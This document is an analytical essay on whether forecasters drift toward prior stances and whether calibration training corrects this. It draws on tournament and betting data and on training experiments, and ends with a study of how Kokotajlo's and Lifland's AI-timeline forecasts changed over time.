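Augenblick and Rabin applied their movement test to ratings by 3,408 forecasters on 291 events from the same tournament. On average, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%, which suggests that the main pattern was over-reaction, base-rate neglect or noise rather than entrenchment. The excess was also a fairly stable personal trait. Among people who gave an above-average number of ratings, the excess in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with the excess in the second half.

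Augenblick and Rabin treated the outcome as the last forecast in each series, recorded as 0% or 100%. People gave only about two ratings per event, so nearly half of the movements in the data were these final jumps. An overconfident forecaster can therefore show excess movement without ever revising. If she answers 90% on claims that prove true 60% of the time, her uncertainty is 0.09, but the squared jump to the outcome averages 0.33. This effect can't explain the whole result, though, because the excess rose to 32% when Augenblick and Rabin left out the final jumps.

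Noise is harder to rule out. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that random errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 points, for ratings near 50%, to produce the whole excess, which they considered implausibly high. But in the experiment by Khaw and colleagues, even the most consistent person's estimates typically differed from her usual one by about ten points. People may be steadier when considering a political question than when watching rings being drawn from a box. If they aren't, errors of ten points would account for roughly 60% of the excess.

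Atanasov and colleagues ran the same test and found that the excess was concentrated among people who made large revisions. Those who made small revisions moved their forecasts by almost the right amount.

These results need not conflict with the simulation, in which slightly larger revisions would have helped, because a forecaster can move too much along the way and still not move far enough in the end. The simulation scored only final forecasts, while the movement test counts every revision. Suppose a forecaster answers 50%, 70%, 55% and then 75%, and the event happens. Her movement is 0.10, but her uncertainty falls by only 0.06. Yet if all her revisions had been 20% larger, she would have finished at 80% and scored better.

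Betting prices came closer to the standard. Augenblick and Rabin examined prices on the betting exchange Betfair during almost 290,000 sporting events and found 4.6% too much movement, or 1.2% after they removed very small trades. The bettors' individual errors may have cancelled out, or people may be better at judging football matches than civil wars. Augenblick and colleagues found that prices tended to move too much early on and too little near the end, so a good average can hide opposite errors.

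Augenblick and Rabin's third dataset shows that a forecast can fail the test without any psychological bias. The baseball website FanGraphs uses an algorithm to estimate each team's chance of winning from the results of past games in similar situations. Its estimates moved about 7% too little. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including that the sport had changed since the earlier games.

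### A slow crowd without slow members

Websites such as Metaculus publish one number for the whole crowd, usually a median. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* examined whether that number lags behind the news. The author attributed day-to-day reversals to noise, but also found slight momentum on the questions with the most predictions. The author estimated by eye that the correlation between one day's change and the next was about 0.1, so a rise of one point would be followed on average by a further rise of about a tenth of a point. The momentum was gone after two days, and the author wasn't convinced it was real.

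This is fairly good evidence against a lag that anyone could exploit from day to day. It is much weaker evidence about drift over months, because a steady drift of a tenth of a point per day would barely affect the correlation between successive daily changes but would add up to nine points in a quarter.

Scott Alexander suggested a reason why a crowd's forecast could lag behind the news even if every member is sensible. For example, 100 people might have answered 80% when news arrives that justifies 10%. If none of them revises, and ten newcomers arrive each day and answer 10%, the crowd's forecast will take days to catch up.

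| Days since the news | Newcomers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 50 | 57% | 80% |
| 9 | 90 | 47% | 80% |
| 11 | 110 | 43% | 10% |

The mean forecast falls for days with no further news, while the median doesn't move at first and then drops all at once. If the answers were more varied, the median would fall gradually too. Both patterns can occur even if nobody holds on to an old belief, because the first 100 people may have changed their minds without updating their forecasts on the website. Alexander noted that Metaculus's actual formula is somewhat better than this simple version, though he thought it didn't avoid the problem entirely.

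A panel's median forecast can also change because people leave. Suppose five panellists put the probability of reaching an AI milestone by a given date at 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%. The median is 40%, but if the two most sceptical panellists lose interest and leave, it rises to 60%. A reader who saw only the medians might think the panellists had drifted toward optimism, even though none of them had changed their forecast.

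An organiser can check whether a shift between rounds comes from changes in who answered by comparing only people who answered in both. That comparison can still mislead, because those who stay may react to news differently from those who leave. It also requires people to answer afresh each time. Tournament organisers usually carry an old forecast forward until the forecaster changes it, so the data can't show whether an unchanged forecast reflects a firm belief or a forecaster who has stopped logging in.

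Averaging forecasts doesn't remove drift that the forecasters share. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues compared ways of combining forecasts from geopolitical tournaments and found that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise.

### What skilled forecasters do better

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses data from the Good Judgment Project to separate three sources of forecasting error. It illustrates them with a forecaster who has to give the probability that two coins will both land heads. With no information, she should say 25%. If she learns how the first coin landed, she should say 0% or 50%, and this variation reflects *information*. If she wrongly thinks each coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, she will say 36%, which is *bias*. If she mistakes the result of an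 unrelated coin for one of the two, she will again say 0% or 50%, but this variation is *noise* because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

Every question was worded so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, so positive bias means overrating the chance of change. The estimates are averages for whole groups, based mainly on ratings made 30 days before each question resolved. Brier scores here run from 0 to 1, not 0 to 2.

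| Measure | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (0 is best) | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information (1 is best) | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise (0 is best) | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

In one model, lower noise accounts for about half of the superforecasters' advantage, lower bias for about a third, and better information for the rest. The superforecasters were selected for past accuracy and worked in teams, so the comparison shows how they differed from other forecasters but not what made them skilled.

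The model's "noise" includes any variation in ratings that is unrelated to the outcomes, not only the random variation in one person's answers, so its results don't establish that noise matters more than drift. If half of a group drifts toward optimism and the other half toward pessimism, the group's average may not move, and the model will count much of their drift as noise. It also counts overconfidence as noise. The superforecasters' low noise score might therefore partly reflect less drift, but there is no way to check this with a model that compares groups on a given day without following anyone's revisions.

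In the last ten days or so before a question resolved, superforecasters became slightly more biased than ordinary teams because they gave change too low a probability. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were trying to win. Lowering a forecast from 5% to 0.5% slightly improves the score if the event doesn't happen, and it usually doesn't. If the true chance is 5%, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.0475 to 0.0495, but a forecaster who wants first place may accept the risk. In a series of forecasts, this would look exactly like entrenchment, even though the forecaster's belief hadn't changed.

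### Looking for a stance that nobody measured

The movement test can miss drift toward individual stances because it measures only movement toward or away from 50%. Suppose that, with no new evidence, one forecaster slides from 40% to 25% and then to her stance of 10%, while another slides from 80% to 65% and then to his stance of 50%. On this test, she moves too little by 0.105 and he moves too much by 0.135. Their average excess is only 0.015, although both drifted all the way back to their stances. The 20% excess in the tournament data is therefore compatible with a good deal of drift.

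Using each person's first rating as a substitute for their stance doesn't solve the problem. To see a return to stance, a researcher needs a first rating, a second that moves away from it, and a third that comes back. People in Atanasov and colleagues' main sample made only two ratings on average. Superforecasters averaged about five, but they are the least likely to represent a typical panel.

Tournament conditions may also discourage drift. Atanasov and colleagues point out that the forecasters, who mostly lived in the United States, probably felt little political passion about questions such as whether Zimbabwe's leader would change. The forecasters could also see their scores and ranks throughout the season, and most questions closed within a few months. Someone who has argued for years that advanced AI is near, and who won't learn the answer for another ten years, has a stronger view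 and less feedback to check it against.

The Good Judgment Project's public forecasts might still support a better test. A researcher could use half of each forecaster's questions to estimate how far that forecaster generally overrates or underrates change, then use the other half to test whether the forecaster's later ratings move in that direction more than other people's ratings of the same events. This would capture only a general leaning toward change or stability, not the forecaster's view of any particular subject, but it would measure that leaning separately from the ratings under study.

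## What calibration training changes

Calibration training could correct drift if drift is a form of miscalibration, training reduces miscalibration, and the improvement carries over to subjects people haven't practised on. In that case, a few hours of trivia questions could make a panel's AI timelines more reliable.

### Drift that calibration can't detect

Suppose a forecaster rates 100 claims in January. She gives 80% to 50 of them, of which 40 will prove true, and 20% to the other 50, of which 10 will prove true, so her ratings are accurate. But she has long believed that nobody can predict events of this kind. Over the next few months, with no relevant news, she slides back to 50% on every claim.

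Half of the 100 claims prove true, so her ratings of 50% are perfectly calibrated, as her January ratings were. Checking only her calibration would therefore miss that her Brier score has worsened from 0.16 to 0.25, because she no longer distinguishes likely claims from unlikely ones.

Now suppose another forecaster, also well calibrated, rates half of the claims at 60% and half at 40%. She keeps thinking about them, learns nothing new, and moves her ratings to 80% and 20%. The claims she now rates at 80% still prove true only 60% of the time. Her Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.28, and this time her calibration record shows the overconfidence.

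The table breaks down both cases and adds a forecaster whose judgements move only part of the way back, to 65% and 35%. Uncertainty is 0.25 in every case.

| Ratings | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20%, accurate | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Slide to 65% and 35% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Slide to 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 60% and 40%, accurate | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
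| Harden to 80% and 20% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Calibration training could help the forecaster whose ratings became too extreme, because she would learn that her 80% should be 60%. It would not help the one whose ratings drifted all the way to 50%. A forecaster whose ratings drifted only partway is underconfident, since claims she rates at 65% prove true 80% of the time. Good training would move her ratings of 65% and 35% back to 80% and 20%, but training that only makes people less confident would move them closer to 50%.

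Drift can also stay hidden when a forecaster drifts in opposite directions on different subjects. Suppose the optimist drifts upward on claims about AI and downward on claims about political change. Of the claims she rates at 60%, half are about AI and half are about political change. If 50% of the AI claims and 70% of the political claims prove true, then 60% prove true overall, and she looks perfectly calibrated unless someone scores the two subjects separately.

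### Two senses of calibration

In *Beliefs Across Time*, Denain and Steinhardt argue that well-calibrated beliefs must have the martingale property. "Calibrated" can mean two things, which is why their claim seems to contradict the case of the forecaster who slid predictably to 50% and was perfectly calibrated before and after.

Ordinary scoring groups forecasts by their stated probability. All claims rated 50% are scored together by the fraction that proved true, whatever the forecaster said about them earlier. This can expose some kinds of drift. Denain and Steinhardt give the example of someone who says every Monday that there is an 80% chance of rain on Friday, and every Tuesday that there is a 20% chance. Both ratings are about the same Fridays, so they can't both match the frequency of rain. But in the slide to 50%, the January ratings of 80% and 20% average 50%, so both the January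 ratings and the later ones can match the frequencies.

A stricter kind of scoring would group claims by the forecaster's whole history of ratings. Of the claims she moved from 80% to 50%, 80% proved true. Of the claims she moved from 20% to 50%, only 20% did. Her rating of 50% was therefore wrong by 30 points in both groups, and the errors cancelled when the scoring pooled them. The stricter standard requires that, at every round,

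P(claim is true | all her ratings so far) = her latest rating

The tower rule implies that a forecaster who meets this standard has the martingale property, so her earlier ratings cannot predict her average revision.

Even this standard can miss drift toward a stance that doesn't show in her ratings. If a researcher has measured that stance separately, it should count as part of the history.

Training people to meet the stricter standard by showing them a tally of their results would be hard because there are so many possible rating histories. With only the 11 ratings from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, a claim can have 121 histories after two rounds and 14,641 after four. A trainer would have to summarise them, perhaps by telling a forecaster, "Of the claims you now rate at 70% after raising them last quarter, 55% proved true." That feedback would address entrenchment directly, but the training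 experiments instead give feedback on calibration in the ordinary sense.

### How much training reduces overconfidence

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people over 11 sessions, each with 200 probability judgements followed by comprehensive feedback. According to *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), the 12 participants' average overconfidence fell from 6.3 percentage points to 2.0. Their squared calibration error fell from 0.015 to 0.005. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and a second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern.

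Koriat and colleagues thought such fast learning suggested that people had learned a simple adjustment to the numbers they reported. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same process. After a few hours of practice, someone may notice that she is right only 65% of the time when she feels 80% sure. She may then start saying 65% whenever she has that feeling, without necessarily changing how she reasons about the question.

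The largest experiment comes from the Good Judgment Project. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed almost 500,000 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training.

The training warned people about overconfidence and gave them a knowledge test with feedback. It also advised them to consider how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions, and to use statistical models where appropriate. The table compares the probability people gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome occurred.

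| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Among people who worked alone, training roughly halved overconfidence. More than half of that reduction came from lower confidence, and the rest from being right more often. The reduction within teams was about as large, but the difference between trained and untrained teams was not statistically significant. Moore and colleagues say they can't tell which parts of the training helped.

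The project tried versions of the training in all four years of the tournament. Trained forecasters who worked alone had Brier scores 6% to 12% better than those of untrained forecasters. In the final year, trained forecasters could mark which of the principles they had used to explain a forecast. Their forecasts tended to be more accurate when they had compared the event with similar past events, though this may be partly because such comparisons are easier on some questions than others.

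Two other studies suggest that shorter or more automated training has little effect. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) gave 153 business students less than half an hour of practice with an app. The students then made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. The researchers based this result on comparisons between students who were alike on measured characteristics, and they call it only a proof of concept.

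Martin and Mandel ran two much larger experiments, with 610 and 871 participants, and found that neither outcome feedback nor performance feedback improved calibration. Participants chose which of two urban areas had more people and said how confident they were. A control group received no feedback. The outcome feedback group saw whether each answer was right and, after each block of questions, their percentage correct. The performance feedback group also saw a score for each answer and, after each block, how overconfident or underconfident they had been.

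The amount of practice may explain part of the difference between these results. If a well-calibrated person gives 20 answers at 80%, luck alone will typically put her share of correct answers about nine points away from 80%. Feedback after a short session may therefore lead her to correct an error she doesn't have. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) note in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more answers. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants gave 200 answers before their first feedback.

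Researchers also disagree about feedback in general. Hegeman and colleagues write that neither outcome feedback nor scoring rules improve calibration. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, by Kelly and Mandel, reviews earlier work and cites several studies in which outcome feedback helped, and one in which it made overconfident people underconfident. It also lists studies in which performance feedback improved calibration, including an experiment by Benson and Önkal whose participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, but it notes two exceptions.

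### Less confidence or better judgement?

Calibration training can reduce overconfidence by teaching people to recognise when they are likely to be wrong, or just by making them less sure of everything. The second effect may not correct drift, because a forecaster who is less sure of everything can still move her estimates toward her stance.

Kelly and Mandel tested the two possibilities on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts, who took a commercial online course lasting three to four hours. Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions and 20 questions that required a range, all about the populations of large urban areas. For example, they judged whether New York had more people than Tokyo and gave a range they were 90% sure contained Toronto's population.

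The analysts' ranges were too narrow before the course and better calibrated afterwards. On the true-or-false questions, they were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. Analysts who improved more on one task didn't tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident without making them better at judging what they knew.

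The study had no control group, so something other than the course might have caused part of the change. But the course repeatedly told people to start with extremely wide ranges, which could easily explain why their ranges improved. Someone forecasting AI could follow the same advice and still drift. For example, she could widen her 90% range for the arrival date from 2030–2045 to 2028–2070, then move the whole range every quarter toward dates that fit her stance.

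Hegeman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a very different kind of training. They asked 300 people recruited online to judge whether white blood cells in photographs were "blasts", immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Participants first rated 100 cells and learned the right answer each time. They then rated another 100 and saw an AI system's prediction after each one. Finally, they rated cells without any help.

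The AI classified about 94% of the cells correctly, but its probabilities were too close to 50% for that level of accuracy. One group saw these original probabilities, another saw recalibrated ones, which were usually close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast". The table gives the participants' own average calibration error before they saw the AI's predictions and in the final test.

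| What participants saw | Before | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| Labels only | 0.067 | 0.067 |

Only the AI's cautious probabilities improved participants' calibration. Hegeman and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers of the group that saw them. On that curve, cells that participants rated 90% likely to be blasts were blasts about 65% of the time before participants saw the AI's predictions, and about 77% of the time in the final test. These figures leave out a small general tendency to answer too low. Participants were still overconfident in the final test, but much less so.

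This group didn't learn which cells deserved more caution, and its ability to tell blasts from other cells improved no more than the other groups' did. Hegeman and colleagues conclude that its members had picked up the AI's general level of certainty, which happened to suit beginners who were far too sure of themselves. People who were already too cautious would presumably have become worse calibrated.

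### Lower confidence leaves the pattern of drift unchanged

A general reduction in confidence makes entrenchment smaller without removing it. Suppose training teaches the forecaster whose ratings rose from 60% to 80%, on claims that proved true 60% of the time, to cut the distance between each rating and 50% to a third. She will now say 60% where she would have said 80%, which is correct. But the same rule lowers her first rating from 60% to 53%, so her ratings still rise.

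After training, her rating still rises without new evidence, from about 53% to 60%. The Martingale Score, the slope that He and colleagues used to measure entrenchment, depends on the ratio of this rise to the distance between her first rating and 50%. Training reduces the rise from 20 points to 6.7 and the distance from 10 points to 3.3, so the ratio is still 2 and the slope doesn't change.

Such training would still be worth having. It improves the Brier score of her later ratings from 0.28 to 0.24 and worsens that of her first ratings by less than 0.005. But she would be well calibrated only at the point for which the rule was right. If her ratings kept becoming more extreme, they would be overconfident again.

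The same rule helps even less with a return to stance. The sceptic first gave the 60% that her evidence justified, then 45%, then 30%. If training had taught her to halve each rating's distance from 50%, she would have said 55%, 47.5% and 40%. Her last rating would be closer to 60%, but her first would be further from it, and her ratings would still fall toward her old view.

To remove the drift itself, training would have to change how people weigh evidence when they revise. The Good Judgment Project's course advised people to adjust a forecast according to how informative the new evidence was. That advice seems more relevant to drift than practice with trivia, but the experiments tested it only in combination with the rest of the course.

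### New subjects and later months

A panel needs training that also helps with questions that differ from the practice questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. According to Koriat and colleagues, the improvement didn't carry over to tasks with the same answer format but a different subject. This suggests that people hadn't simply learned how often they were right when they said they were 80% sure, since that lesson should have applied to any subject.

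Evidence from forecasting is more encouraging. Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave their students generic training and found some improvement on football forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project, the training included a test of general knowledge, and participants then forecast world events, such as whether the United Nations would recognise a Palestinian state. But the training also taught forecasting methods, so the improvement doesn't show that practice with general knowledge alone makes forecasts better.

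The project provides the best evidence that the benefits of training can last. People took the hour-long course before they made any forecasts, and their overconfidence was lower throughout a forecasting year of about nine months. Moore and colleagues were surprised to find no sign that the effect faded. They say the benefits of two earlier courses, by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff and by Stone and Opel, faded over time and carried over only to a limited extent.

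The effect may have lasted because forecasters saw their scores regularly, which Moore and colleagues think may have helped them retain what they had learned. The project gave forecasters their Brier scores once ten questions had closed and updated the scores each time another question closed. But scores alone don't seem to have been enough, since people with three years of experience in the tournament were no better calibrated than people in their first year. Practice may also have helped while the training faded, so that the two effects cancelled, but Moore and colleagues consider that speculation.

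Other experiments provide little evidence about how long the effects of training last. Most of Kelly and Mandel's analysts took the second test within five days of finishing the course, and half within about a day. Hegeman and colleagues tested people in the same session as the training, which took about an hour in total, and used the same kind of cell throughout.

### Writing down reasons against one's answer

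Some remedies are meant to change how people weigh evidence before they choose a number. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people become overconfident because they look for reasons that support the answer they have chosen and neglect reasons against it. If so, having people write down both kinds of reasons should help even without feedback.

The experiment used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The analysis covered 68 people, who first answered ten questions in the ordinary way. For another ten, they listed every reason they could think of for and against each answer and rated the strength of each reason before choosing an answer and saying how sure they were. They spent about three minutes on each question.

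Overconfidence fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8, and squared calibration error fell from 0.022 to 0.005. The Brier score improved from 0.246, about what always answering 50% would give, to 0.209. People became slightly less confident and chose the right answer slightly more often, though that second change was not statistically significant. Calibration improved about as much as it had after 11 sessions of training in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's study.

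A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons mattered. Everyone first answered 30 questions in the ordinary way. For the next 30, they chose an answer, wrote down one or two reasons, and then said how confident they were.

| Reasons people wrote | Overconfidence without reasons | With reasons | Calibration error without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting | 9.8 points | 9.4 points | 0.020 | 0.018 |
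| One against | 7.4 points | 5.2 points | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points | 0.012 | 0.006 |

Only writing a reason against the answer produced a statistically significant improvement in calibration. Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, as we would expect if people think of supporting reasons anyway. Calibration error fell as much among people who wrote one reason of each kind as among those who wrote only a reason against, so the experiment doesn't show that adding a supporting reason cancels the benefit.

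Writing a single contrary reason had a small effect, and some people couldn't do it. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people in that group because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons. People who can't think of a reason against their own answer may be the ones who most need to consider one.

Later evidence is mixed. The commercial course that Kelly and Mandel tested also taught people to assume they were wrong and explain why, but the analysts still became more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Kelly and Mandel add that similar techniques, such as considering alternatives to one's best guess, have received little support. In language models, the "critical thinking" prompt that He and colleagues used had little effect on entrenchment.

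Even so, asking for contrary reasons fits the likely causes of entrenchment better than practice with numbers does. If the optimist remembers five reasons to expect advanced AI soon and one to doubt it, the exercise addresses that imbalance directly. She might then stay at 60% instead of rising to 70%. A rule that made her less confident in general would have lowered both ratings.

But asking for reasons against the current rating could make a return to stance worse. At 60%, the sceptic leans toward thinking that advanced AI will arrive by 2035, so the reasons against her rating are her old arguments for scepticism. Writing them down each quarter might bring her back to scepticism sooner. She would do better to write down the strongest evidence against her original stance, including the evidence that moved her to 60%. An organiser therefore has to know her original stance to ask for the right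 reasons. If nobody has measured it, asking everyone for reasons on both sides, as in the first experiment by Koriat and colleagues, would be a reasonable substitute.

### Repeated ratings of the same claim

These experiments measured calibration across many different claims, not whether training reduces drift in a person's repeated ratings of the same claim. The idea that training corrects drift is therefore inferred from its effect on overconfidence, and applying it to AI timelines requires a further inference. *From Drift to Coherence* comes closest to a direct test. It fine-tuned language models and measured stability, but not movement toward an initial leaning.

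Moore and colleagues followed confidence and accuracy over the life of each question in the tournament. The two rose together as the months passed, and confidence remained slightly too high by a fairly constant amount. If people had generally become entrenched, their confidence should have risen faster than their accuracy, so this is evidence against strong entrenchment across the tournament as a whole. It doesn't rule out drift toward individual stances, which could cancel out in the average.

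Training also seems to have changed how people revised. In the tournament's first year, trained forecasters made more forecasts per question than untrained ones, and this accounted for part of their advantage in accuracy. The pattern was not statistically clear in later years. Atanasov and colleagues found that smaller revisions also accounted for part of the benefit of training. Smaller and more frequent revisions could mean that people followed the evidence more closely, or that they were drifting steadily toward their stance.

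The blood-cell experiment did collect repeated ratings. Participants saw 20 of the cells in all three phases, and in the final test they saw another 40 cells twice without feedback. Hegeman and colleagues analysed only the first rating of each cell. The 40 pairs of ratings could show whether people's second ratings moved further from 50%, and whether this happened less among those who had seen the cautious probabilities. But people have no long-held views about a particular blood cell, so this would test only entrenchment in a recent judgement.

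The Good Judgment Project's data could support a better test, because the project assigned the training at random and recorded people's revisions. A researcher could compare the slope on the previous rating between trained and untrained forecasters. Correcting for noise requires at least three ratings of the same claim, which would limit the comparison to people who revised often. If training only lowers confidence in general, the two slopes should be about the same, even though the trained group is better calibrated.

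## Repeated forecasts of advanced AI

The training experiments rarely followed a person's rating of a single claim over time. Published forecasts of advanced AI do, some over several years. In some series the same people answer again, so a changed forecast means that someone changed their mind. In others, such as the Metaculus community forecast, the respondents change between rounds, so the headline date can move even if nobody has revised a view.

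### Two forecasters since AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind the AI 2027 scenario, have published an unusually detailed record of their forecasts. It covers three main milestones:

- An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
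- *AGI*, in their usage, is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The table gives their median dates.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Early timeline models, plus Lifland's allowance for their flaws | Unclear |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a colleague's analysis. Lifland: a corrected model, and evidence that AI slowed some programmers down | Unclear |
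| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than in the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model | Unclear |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, plus personal adjustments | Unclear |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | The same | Unclear |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding than expected | Unclear |
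| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on programmers' speed and company revenue | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 | The same | The same |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | A report on the pace of progress at Anthropic | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

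The AGI dates come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Overall, in 2025 both men moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier.

The first reversal came in April 2026, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). It was based mainly on measurements by METR, a research group that estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete. A new version of the measurements showed faster growth, and newly tested models kept up with the trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Their AGI medians moved about a year and a half earlier as well.

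An estimate from METR also prompted the November revision. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

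### Dates that don't belong on the same line

Between August and November, Kokotajlo moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from the end of 2028 to 2027, about a year sooner. Lifland moved his by about three years. A plot of only the latest median from each update would show hardly any change for Kokotajlo, because it would mix two milestones, running from November 2027 for an automated coder to 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher.

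The condition on the forecasts also changed. Until August, the forecasters had not settled whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Their published materials implied that the dates did, but some forecasters were assuming the opposite. They then decided to forecast what would happen if progress went as fast as technically feasible. A forecaster might give a 50% chance of an automated coder by 2030 if there is no slowdown, and a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2030. Her unconditional probability would be 40%. If she switched from the unconditional forecast to the conditional one, her stated probability would rise by ten percentage points even though her beliefs hadn't changed.

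A forecast can also change more than its predicted date suggests. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes the forecasters' August timelines as only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved about seven months earlier between April and August. Four and a half months had also passed, so his median wait fell from about 27 months to 15. To compare revisions fairly, a researcher would need the probability of the same milestone by the same date, under the same condition.

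### Did their forecasts return to an old view?

Kokotajlo's forecasts seem to have moved back towards his earlier position. His median forecast for AGI stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, then moved to the end of 2030 over the next year. By November 2026, he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and he and his colleagues gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

However, the result depends on when the record starts. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and Lifland later inferred a median of roughly 2070 from this. If that was his prior view, nearly all his movement since then has been away from it. By November 2020, he gave about a 50% chance that humanity would pass the "point of no return" by 2030. Nobody measured his general view separately before the series began, and no starting year is an obvious choice.

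Lifland's record makes drift a less likely explanation for the November revision. His AGI median was 2060 in 2021, and the earliest it reached in the following years was 2031. Moving to 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher took him further from his original view. If each man had been returning to his original view, their dates should have moved apart, but both reached the same year after the same report.

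Other forecasters moved in the same directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* covers people who had published at least two dated AGI forecasts with some measure of uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier. During 2025, only one person did so, while several others and the Metaculus community moved theirs later. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier. The comparison is rough because it treats fairly different definitions as similar and rounds the forecasts to four dates.

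Shared news could explain these shared movements better than each forecaster's attachment to an old view. But forecasters also influence one another. In 2024, Lifland moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035, a change he attributed partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo moved his to the end of 2029 after a conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and he later set one of his model's inputs partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt. If forecasters influence each other toward a common view, their dates may move together and still drift.

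### When the model changes

Some revisions came from corrections to the forecasters' models rather than changes in the world. In April 2025, Lifland's model in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) predicted that a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly harder than an automated coder, would arrive in 2027. An updated version in May predicted 2029, and the upper end of its 80% range moved from 2039 to 2052. Correcting a mistake isn't drift, but attachment to a view can still affect which results a forecaster checks for mistakes.

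It can also affect the choice of inputs. In August, the forecasters used a simple model of *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2 and thought an automated coder would require 20. The model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, this takes about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

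| Months per doubling | Wait from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 5 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 6 | 25 months | September 2028 |

Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months was a judgement. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied about 3.6 months, unless the staff had been overestimating the uplift by a growing amount. He chose five partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the doubling time was longer. A sceptic could reasonably choose six months. Two people with the same evidence could therefore calculate dates ten months apart.

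In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views when choosing inputs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland saw the simple model's results before setting his uplift inputs. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three methods gave him similar dates. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he chose the inputs for all three, and a bias toward earlier or later dates could have affected each one.

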